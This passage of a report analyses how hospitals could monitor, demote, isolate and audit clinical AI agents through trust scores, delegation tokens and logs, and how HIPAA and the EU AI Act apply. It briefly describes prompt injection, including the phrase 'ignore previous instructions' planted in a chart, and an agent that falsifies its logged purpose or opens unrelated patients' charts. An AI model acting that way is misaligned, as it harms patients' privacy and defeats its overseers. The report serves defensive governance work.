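Most alarms may well be false even with a good detector, because serious misbehaviour should be rare. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one call in 1,000, and the detector catches 90% of these calls but also flags 1% of the ordinary ones. In 100,000 calls it would raise 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so a hospital that removed permissions after every alarm would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

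### Slow decline

An agent can also get worse gradually, for example as its drug guidelines go out of date. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a policy that turned out to miss exactly this. Their policy has six levels of authority, from 0 to 5, and calculates a readiness score from three inputs between 0 and 1:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

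The levels begin at readiness scores of 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. To move up a level, an agent must score at least 0.05 above the next boundary three times in a row. It moves down only if its score drops by more than 0.10 in a single step, and then it falls immediately to the level that matches its new score.

Suppose a policy lowers an agent's level only after a large single drop in readiness. An agent at level 4 drops from 0.70 to 0.58 overnight and is moved to level 3. A second agent at level 4 also starts at 0.70 but loses 0.09 a week for six weeks. Its readiness is now 0.16, which supports only level 0, but it remains at level 4 because no single drop was large enough.

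The team ran the policy on 100 simulated histories in which the agent's condition got worse over 20 steps. They compared it with a symmetric policy, which moves an agent up or down only after three readings in a row beyond a boundary. The table shows how many of the 20 steps the agent spent with more authority than its readiness supported.

| Decline spread over | Histories in which Shihab and colleagues' policy demoted the agent | Steps with too much authority | Same, under the symmetric policy |
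|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100 of 100 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 steps | 4 of 100 | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| 10 steps | 0 of 100 | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| 20 steps | 0 of 100 | 15.9 | 9.9 |

With the slowest decline, the policy did slightly worse than one that never changed the agent's level (15.4 steps). Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on the level of readiness, but they haven't tested it. Slow declines are less of a problem for AgentCap's rule, because a rising anomaly rate lowers the score even if the rate rises slowly. The rule still depends on something flagging each outdated recommendation as an anomaly.

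The policy also makes an agent's authority depend on its history. In one constructed case, two agents with identical trust, stability and risk ended up at levels 0 and 3. This is partly intentional, because an agent that failed yesterday shouldn't regain full authority after one morning of good behavior. But a ward manager who saw only the current readings couldn't tell why one agent may book appointments and the other may not.

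No real agent took part in the simulation. The three inputs were synthetic, and the levels had no actual permissions attached to them.

### A separate floor for safety

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a post by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a pattern that scores an agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. The score places the agent in one of four tiers, from read-only to full access. The post gives no test results, and AWS sells the services the pattern runs on.

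With these weights, an agent that scored zero on safety and 100 on everything else would get 80 overall, enough for the third tier, which AWS calls "Trusted". The pattern therefore sets a separate minimum for safety, and an agent that falls below it moves down at once, whatever its total. Promotion is slower, because an agent must hold a score of 76 throughout the 50 actions to enter the third tier. It can stay there with 71, and this gap keeps an agent near the boundary from switching back and forth.

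Human judgement also affects the safety score. If operators reject 30% of the agent's proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 70. A hospital would need to define rejection carefully. Physicians in the pilot study of AI-drafted clinic notes edited about 85% of the drafts, so if every edit counted as a rejection, the safety score couldn't exceed about 15.

AWS also demotes an agent when software detects prompt injection, which it does partly by matching known phrases in tool calls. On a ward, legitimate text could trigger a match. For example, a cardiology letter might tell the family doctor to ignore previous instructions about the diuretic, and the discharge agent might correctly copy that sentence into the summary. Anyone who can get a letter into the chart could also plant such a phrase to get the agent demoted. Blocking the suspicious call immediately makes sense, but one match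 is weak grounds for demoting the agent.

AWS's lowest tier still lets an agent read data. Moving an agent to that tier would stop it from making bad changes, but a clinical agent that had been opening patients' charts without a valid reason would keep the permission it abused.

### Fixed states instead of a score

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, argue against what they call "opaque trust scores". They propose four named states (normal, restricted, quarantined and reviewed) and want clear events, such as repeated refusals or a failed integrity check, to move an agent between them. They haven't tested the idea, and they don't set out what an agent may do in each state. For the discharge agent, a hospital might fill it in like this:

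| State | What puts the agent there | What it may do | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Approval for the ward | Everything in its permission table | – |
| Restricted | Physicians correct three doses in a week | Read this patient's chart and draft text | The ward's lead physician |
| Quarantined | It tries to open another patient's chart twice, or to send data to an unlisted address | Nothing | The security team and the lead physician together |
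| Reviewed | Investigators have found the cause | Work on stored cases only | The committee that first approved it |

The main advantage is that staff can understand what happened. A physician can work out what to check from "Restricted since Tuesday after three dose corrections" but not from "trust 0.39". The hospital can also treat different faults differently, whereas AgentCap's default rule applies the same 30% cut for every anomaly.

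A score can still combine many small signs that no single rule would catch, but this advantage is limited because the score has to cross a threshold before anything happens. When anomalies come close together, AgentCap's score amounts to a count, and the agent loses write access after two anomalies and is isolated after three. Sharma and Shah also concede that some triggers may rely on detectors that can be wrong, so fixed states don't eliminate false alarms. For a hospital, states are probably the better basis for removing permissions, and a falling score is a good reason for someone to review the agent's recent work.

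### Evidence from health care

No published trial appears to have tested automatic privilege reduction for a clinical agent in a working hospital. AgentCap was tested outside health care, and Shihab and colleagues used invented signals.

The closest study is another simulation. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) modelled three imaginary health-care organizations over six months, under their own framework and three alternatives. Their framework includes a kill switch and automatically revokes an agent's credentials when the agent is retired. In the medium-sized organization, the median time to revoke credentials was 3.1 days under their framework and 15.5 days under a generic risk-management approach.

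These figures depend on the team's assumptions. They gave their own framework a 78–92% chance of detecting each problem and the generic approach 25–50%, so their framework's better results are unsurprising. None of the seven kinds of event they simulated was a false alarm. They acknowledge that there are no data yet from real use of the framework.

Even the better figure would be far too slow for a misbehaving agent, which could open thousands of charts in a day. The measure covers agents that have retired or changed jobs, so it doesn't show how fast the kill switch would work. AgentCap's software checks for revocation before each call, and AWS says its emergency stop typically takes effect within seconds.

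The nearest comparison in patient care is Utah's prescription pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) confirms that a physician was still approving every renewal in April, so the AI had no independent authority to revoke.

### When an agent stops halfway through a task

Suppose the discharge agent has booked the cardiology visit and drafted a summary that lists the diuretic. Before it can prepare the order for the drug, a false alarm removes its write access. The physician signs the summary, and the woman with heart failure goes home with instructions to take a drug that nobody has ordered. If the agent had never started, someone would have done the whole discharge by hand and probably noticed that the drug hadn't been ordered.

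Interruptions like this could be common, since *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* says an agent's sequence of actions can last hours or days. The paper calls for clear protocols for passing work between software and clinicians. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) says revocation must stop new delegated work and define what happens to operations already under way. Sharma and Shah would have the software cancel unfinished requests, revoke the agent's tokens and write a final record. If the software can't cancel a request, it should record how to make up for the effects.

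On the ward, a handover might go like this:

1. The software blocks new calls by the agent and by any other agent working for it. In the scheme that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes, revoking one credential also cancels every credential derived from it.
2. The software checks the EHR to see which actions took effect. It shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of them.
3. It marks the draft summary as incomplete and blocks signing.
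4. It sends a named nurse or physician a list of what is done and what isn't, with the time the patient is due to leave.
5. If nobody accepts the list within a few minutes, it alerts the next person.

How quickly someone must take over depends on the task. A clinic booking can wait until the afternoon, but if an agent is monitoring patients after surgery, as in Pylarinou and colleagues' design, nurses have to resume their own checks immediately.

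Narrowing an agent's access is sometimes safer than stopping it completely. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends narrowing an agent's scope, on terms the parties agree in advance, where a complete stop would cause significant loss. A hospital could remove only the permission that the signal concerns. After several wrong doses, the discharge agent might lose the order tool but still help to finish the summary. If it also opened the charts of patients unrelated to its task, it should lose read access as well.

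The hospital also has to decide whether to demote one copy of the agent or all of them. If the model is at fault, every ward has the same problem, but stopping every copy at once creates a lot of work for staff. Dhar and colleagues reported a saving of about 14 minutes per discharge summary. If 150 patients were due to leave that day, staff would need about 35 more hours to write the summaries, and they would need to remember how to write them without the agent.

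An agent can avoid leaving some tasks half-finished by handing over doubtful cases before it acts. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* tested this on benchmarks made from hospital records. On a task with seven diseases, the agent was right in 90.0% of cases. When it kept only the cases in which its diagnosis was highly consistent, it was right in 98.9% of those, but it handed over about half of all cases. A mistaken handover does much less harm than a mistaken demotion because the agent loses one case but keeps its permissions.

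### Getting permissions back

A warning can change how a person behaves. HIPAA Journal reports on a medical centre that emailed some employees who had opened records without authorization. Of those who got the email, 2% did it again, compared with 40% of those who didn't. Suspending an agent for a week, however, leaves it unchanged unless someone changes the model, its instructions or its data.

Restoration should therefore depend on the cause:

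- If the alarm was false, the hospital can return the permissions immediately, cancel the reduction in the score and correct the detector.
- If someone attacked the agent, staff need to remove the malicious text from its reach and test whether similar text still works.
- If the agent was at fault, the hospital needs a corrected version or an older one. AWS's pattern brings back the last stable version when it demotes an agent.

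AgentCap doesn't describe a way out of isolation. An isolated agent can't regain trust by behaving well, because AgentCap refuses all its requests and each refusal lowers its trust further. A person would have to intervene, which is reasonable after three real anomalies but a nuisance if they were false alarms.

An agent that has lost only its write access can still regain trust by looking up laboratory results, but 111 lookups without an error are poor evidence that it will now order the diuretic correctly. The hospital could instead let it draft orders for a physician to approve, so that the evidence comes from the task it failed.

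Formal tests can help if they are large enough. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a system, tested outside health care, in which an agent must pass an evaluation and get a person's approval before release. In the demonstration, six agents answered five prompts each and all passed, but five correct answers out of five are compatible with a true error rate as high as 45%.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* advises teams to write down in advance what will suspend a system, such as performance below a threshold or a confirmed adverse event. A hospital should set the conditions for return at the same time, before anyone is under pressure to get a popular agent working again. These can differ by permission. Sixty bookings in a row without an error would put the upper limit on the agent's error rate at about 5%, which might be acceptable for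 appointments that a clerk can correct by phone.

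## Identity, logs and responsibility for an agent's access

Before a hospital can suspend an agent or restore its permissions, it has to know what that agent did. Suppose the discharge agent, a scheduling agent and a note-writing agent all work under one physician's login, and one of them opens the chart of a patient the physician has never treated. The log shows only the physician's name, so the hospital doesn't know which agent to suspend or whose trust score to lower. Disabling the login would stop all three agents, as it would with a shared service account, but it would also lock out the physician.

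The hospital also needs to know whom the agent was working for and why. Looking up a potassium result is routine when a physician has asked for a discharge, but the same look-up may be a privacy breach if the patient went home last month and nobody has asked for anything.

### One access, from request to audit

Here is how the discharge agent's request for the heart-failure patient's potassium result would go in a hospital that records all of this:

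1. The agent identifies itself with a credential that the hospital issued to this agent and no other.
2. It presents a delegation, a signed token showing that the physician gave it the job. The token names both of them and expires when the task ends.
3. The request carries a purpose, "prepare discharge", and the number of the task.
4. The gate checks the identity, the delegation and the purpose, and the EHR returns the result.
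5. Software that the agent can't alter writes a log entry.
6. An auditor, or a program working for one, later compares the entry with the task.

The entry might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | What the auditor couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Discharge agent, copy 3, November version | Which agent to suspend, and whether an update caused the fault |
| Acting for | The ward physician | Whose authority the agent used |
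| Purpose | Prepare discharge, task 4471 | Whether it had a reason to look |
| Patient | The woman with heart failure | Whether the chart belonged to the task |
| Request | Potassium results, last seven days | How much it asked for |
| Outcome | Allowed, one result returned | How much it received |
| Time | 2:14 p.m. | Whether the task was still open |

If the agent fills in the purpose field itself, it can write "prepare discharge" even when it is following an injected instruction. It is safer for the EHR to copy the purpose from the task that the physician created.

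Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, want logs to also include the agent's reasoning, even the plans it rejected. That could help an investigator work out why the agent opened a chart, though a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what drove its behaviour. A fuller log is also a bigger privacy risk. The companion report cites Google's warning that logs can contain sensitive data and so need protection. The hospital could log a reference to the potassium result instead of its value.

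Nobody can read all these entries. If 150 patients go home in a day and each discharge takes 27 tool calls, the average in *PhysicianBench*, the agents produce 4,050 entries, which would take more than 22 hours to read at 20 seconds each. Software can do most of the sorting by checking that the patient matches the task and that the task was open. If it flags 1% of the entries, a person can read those in about 14 minutes. The log has to include every look-up, since you often can't tell from an agent's answer what it read.

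### Acting as the clinician or on her behalf

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to sign in as the physician, with her access. The hospital needs no new accounts, and closing her login when she leaves also ends the agent's access. Existing guidance gives this some support. HIPAA requires a unique identifier for each user, and the Military Health System's *Access Controls* (2022) explains that systems use the identifier to track actions "taken by or on behalf of that user". On that reading, the agent's look-ups can properly appear under the physician's name.

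But after a fault, the hospital needs to distinguish the physician's own actions from those the agent took on her behalf. The physician needs this too, because otherwise she can't show that she never opened the stranger's chart. Monitoring software also can't hold the agent to a stricter limit on charts than the physician if both appear under one name.

Giving the agent a separate identity solves this, but it can bring back the problems of a service account. If the identity has its own standing access to every chart on the ward, the hospital knows which agent acted but not for whom. Permanent accounts are also a poor fit for some agents. Bengio and colleagues point out that many systems now create agents for a single task, copy them and delete them too quickly for anyone to manage a lasting credential for each.

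The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, argues that agents should stop acting as if they were the user. In its "on-behalf-of" model, which the companion report describes, an agent proves both its own identity and what the user has allowed it to do. A hospital could then limit each request to what the agent, the physician and the task all permit:

access = agent's permissions ∩ physician's permissions ∩ task's permissions

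The symbol ∩ means the overlap, so a single "no" is enough to refuse the request.

| Request | Agent | Physician | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the woman's potassium result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the potassium result of the patient in the next bed | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Sign the diuretic order | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Prepare an order for a drug that only cardiologists may prescribe | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |

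An agent with inherited access could take the actions in the second and third rows, because the physician may do both. On-behalf-of delegation is therefore the better choice for most clinical work. The Model Context Protocol supports it, and an extension lets an organization's own identity system decide which tools an agent may use for a given user. A hospital still has to check that its EHR records the agent's name, which it won't if the connector turns the request into an ordinary login by the physician.

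An agent's task may also outlast the shift of the physician who delegated it. Suppose the physician goes home at seven while the agent is waiting for a blood test due at nine. Bengio and colleagues want organizations to decide in advance whether the agent's credential then expires, passes to someone else or needs a new authorization. For the diuretic order, a new authorization makes the most sense, because the night physician will have to sign the order and may not want the discharge to go ahead.

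An agent can keep its name while the vendor replaces its model, so the companion report recommends checking and certifying the agent's identity again after a material change. That would also give the hospital a reason to run the new tests that an update calls for.

### HIPAA's rules on access and logs

HIPAA's Security Rule dates from 2003 and doesn't mention AI agents, but it covers software. *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires hospitals and their business associates to limit access to systems that hold electronic PHI to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights. They must also assign each user a unique name or number, record and examine activity in those systems, verify the identity of whoever seeks access, and have a procedure for getting data in an emergency.

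These legal duties already apply when a hospital uses an agent, but they are quite loose. The section doesn't require a separate identity for an agent that works for a physician, a purpose for each access, or any particular content in the log. A hospital might comply with a log that shows only the physician's name, but it would then struggle to examine what the agent had done.

In January 2025, HHS proposed much more detailed duties in HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025).

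| Subject | Rule in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Verify a "person or entity" | Verify a "person or technology asset" |
| Logs | Record and examine activity | Record and monitor all activity in real time, and alert staff to signs of unauthorized activity |
| Changes to a user's privileges | No specific sign-in requirement | Multi-factor authentication if the change affects what the user could do to patient data |
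| Inventory of technology | Not in the text, though HHS considers it part of the required risk analysis | Required in writing |

According to *AI Meets HIPAA Security*, an analysis by the law firm Bradley, the inventory would have to identify AI that interacts with electronic PHI. This would make unapproved agents harder to overlook, but only if someone found them first.

The requirement in the third row could interfere with graduated trust. Multi-factor authentication requires a person to give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. If an agent counts as a user, software that removes its write access after two anomalies is changing a user's privileges, and overnight there may be nobody to enter the code. HHS probably had human administrators in mind. A hospital could argue that the person who approved the rule for reducing permissions had already authenticated, but the proposed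 text leaves this unclear. A delay would matter much less when the hospital is widening an agent's access, since a person ought to approve that anyway.

The proposal isn't law, and the current rule stays in effect during the rulemaking, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action. The law firm suspects that only the less controversial parts will survive. Under the proposed timetable, hospitals would have 240 days from publication to comply with most of the rule, so if it is published in July 2027, the deadline would be about March 2028.

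The EHR Association, which represents companies that make EHR software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposed HIPAA security rule would tie passwords to the advice of "authoritative sources" without naming any, leaving organizations to guess what compliance means. Password advice would be of little use for an agent, which usually signs in with a key or a token.

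This proposal is separate from the HIPAA changes that HHS finalized in November 2026, which amend the Privacy Rule. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul* stresses that those changes do not affect the Security Rule. HHS had also considered adding an exception to the minimum necessary standard for care coordination, but National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* reports that public comments persuaded it not to.

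### Human oversight and sandboxes in the EU

The EU AI Act's duties are more specific, but the most relevant ones don't apply yet. For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires automatic logs throughout the system's life, and Article 14 requires human oversight that fits the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system, and they must stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on its output.

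Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these requirements, and *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act* (Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina, 2026) gives the new dates. The requirements start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which may include AI in essential public services related to health care. They start on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need an outside assessment. An agent that only books clinic visits may fall outside both groups. One that proposes diuretic doses could count as a medical device, and the later date would then apply.

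Lawmakers wrote the Act with fairly static systems in mind. Flores Ceballos and colleagues note that the European Commission's guidance still treats the concept of an agent as unsettled. They propose working out the details in regulatory sandboxes, where a company, hospital or research institution tests a system under a regulator's supervision before it goes on the market. Every member state must have at least one sandbox by August 2, 2027.

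In the sandbox, the agent's software would log each access to a clinical record and link it to a purpose, a nonhuman identity and a responsible person or organization. In an example close to the discharge agent, an agent that coordinates care after a hospital stay could see appointment schedules, referrals and pending test results. Testers would check that it opened nothing else, and the hospital would review any other access as seriously as an unjustified look-up by a member of staff.

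The law requires member states to set up the sandboxes, but this way of running them is only a recommendation, which Flores Ceballos and colleagues haven't tested. The timing is good, since the sandboxes should open four months before the first high-risk duties begin. A sandbox could also test the auditors. Testers could plant 20 unjustified look-ups among several thousand ordinary ones, then measure how many the hospital found and how long it took. Countries may run their sandboxes differently, so the same agent could get a strict test in one and an easy test in another. Flores Ceballos and colleagues want common evaluation criteria for this reason.

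### Advice on agents' identity and privileges

Most official texts that deal directly with agents are advisory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far produced a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST (2026) describes it as preparation for a possible project on applying existing identity standards to agents, with suitable authorization controls on the data and tools they can reach. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a conference talk by one of its authors. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the comments and is still taking feedback (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*), so a hospital can't yet cite the concept paper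 as a standard.

In a later post that draws on those comments, NIST observes that many of the weaknesses in agent systems have been problems in identity management for decades. The exposed keys at Commure fit that description. According to Ferrum Health's summary of their guidance, US and allied cybersecurity agencies make a similar point about shared service credentials.

Bengio and colleagues report that NIST and its AI centre have suggested finely graded levels of trust for tool-using agents, depending on the setting. This is close to graduated trust, but a hospital would still have to choose the levels and the evidence for each.

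The Singapore companion report gives the most practical division of responsibilities. Developers should tie permissions to the task, build in checks before each tool call, and limit how often the agent may call a tool. The deploying organization should decide which actions need fresh authorization and prevent the agent from getting excessive access to the computer it runs on. Cloud companies should supply isolated environments for running it. For the discharge agent, the vendor would build the checks, and the hospital would decide that opening a psychiatric note requires the physician's approval.

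Bengio and colleagues call least privilege one of the clearest areas of agreement among the frameworks they compared, but add that it isn't yet an enforceable regulation. This slightly understates the law for US hospitals, because HIPAA's limits on access, though loose, are enforceable and cover software.

### Who may answer for harm

Suppose the discharge agent prepares an order for the diuretic at twice the dose the physician chose. The physician signs it without noticing the error, and two days later the patient faints at home and breaks her hip. At least three parties may be held responsible.

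| Party | Why it might be responsible | What good records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | She signed the order | What the approval screen displayed, and whether she opened the potassium result |
| Hospital | It chose the agent, set its permissions and decided how many orders she had to review | Earlier wrong doses, and what anyone did about them |
| Vendor | It built the agent and may have changed the model | Which version ran, and whether the hospital knew about the update |

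More than one party may be at fault, and countries have different laws on how to divide the blame. A contract can also shift the cost between the hospital and the vendor. In the EU, a hospital that develops its own agent may count as its provider and take on a provider's duties. Flores Ceballos and colleagues worry that hospitals often lack the technical and organizational capacity for this.

*Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and found accountability and liability among the leading concerns. It warns that responsibility can spread across clinicians, institutions and developers, especially when an agent carries out many steps and uses outside tools. Only 12 of the sources covered agents as the review strictly defines them, and the search ended in June 2025. The review is good evidence of people's concerns, but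 not of how courts will decide who is liable.

Poor records tend to shift blame to the physician. If the agent writes a faulty draft under her login and she signs it, the log attributes both the draft and the signature to her. The vendor can then argue that nothing in the log points to its product, and the hospital may be unable to prove that the agent wrote the draft.

### The objection to the clinician's signature

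Some critics go further and see the signature itself as a way to shift blame onto the physician. She didn't choose the agent and can't see most of what it read. The hospital decides how many drafts she has to check and how much time she gets, and the vendor decides what the agent can do. On this view, her signature on the order protects the hospital and the vendor, but not her or the patient.

There is a reasonable case for relying on the physician's signature, because she knows the patient and is better placed than anyone else involved to refuse to sign. Senior physicians also answer for trainees' work that they haven't watched from start to finish. But they can ask a trainee what she checked and learn her weaknesses over several months, which is harder with an agent whose model may be replaced within days.

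The objection is strongest when approval is a formality. Xu and colleagues want clinicians to review an agent's work and keep "final authority" over it. For that authority to mean much, the physician needs to see the evidence, have enough time to read it, and be able to correct the order or stop the agent. Article 14 will require similar abilities. If she has 15 seconds for each order and a manager who complains about delays, she is responsible for orders she has no real authority over. The hospital should then share the blame for an error she missed, because it set those conditions.

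Even when a clinician reviews an order carefully, her signature covers only the order, not what the agent read beforehand. If the agent opened an unrelated patient's chart at 2:14, she didn't approve that by signing a diuretic order at 2:20, and she may not know it happened. Naming her as responsible for every look-up would repeat the same mistake on a larger scale.

The EU sandbox proposal allows the responsible party to be an organization, which seems fairer for look-ups. The hospital set the agent's permissions, so it should answer for look-ups that they allowed. The vendor should answer for any look-up that its gate let through but should have refused. The physician would remain responsible for the task she assigned and for the order, provided she had a fair chance to check it.
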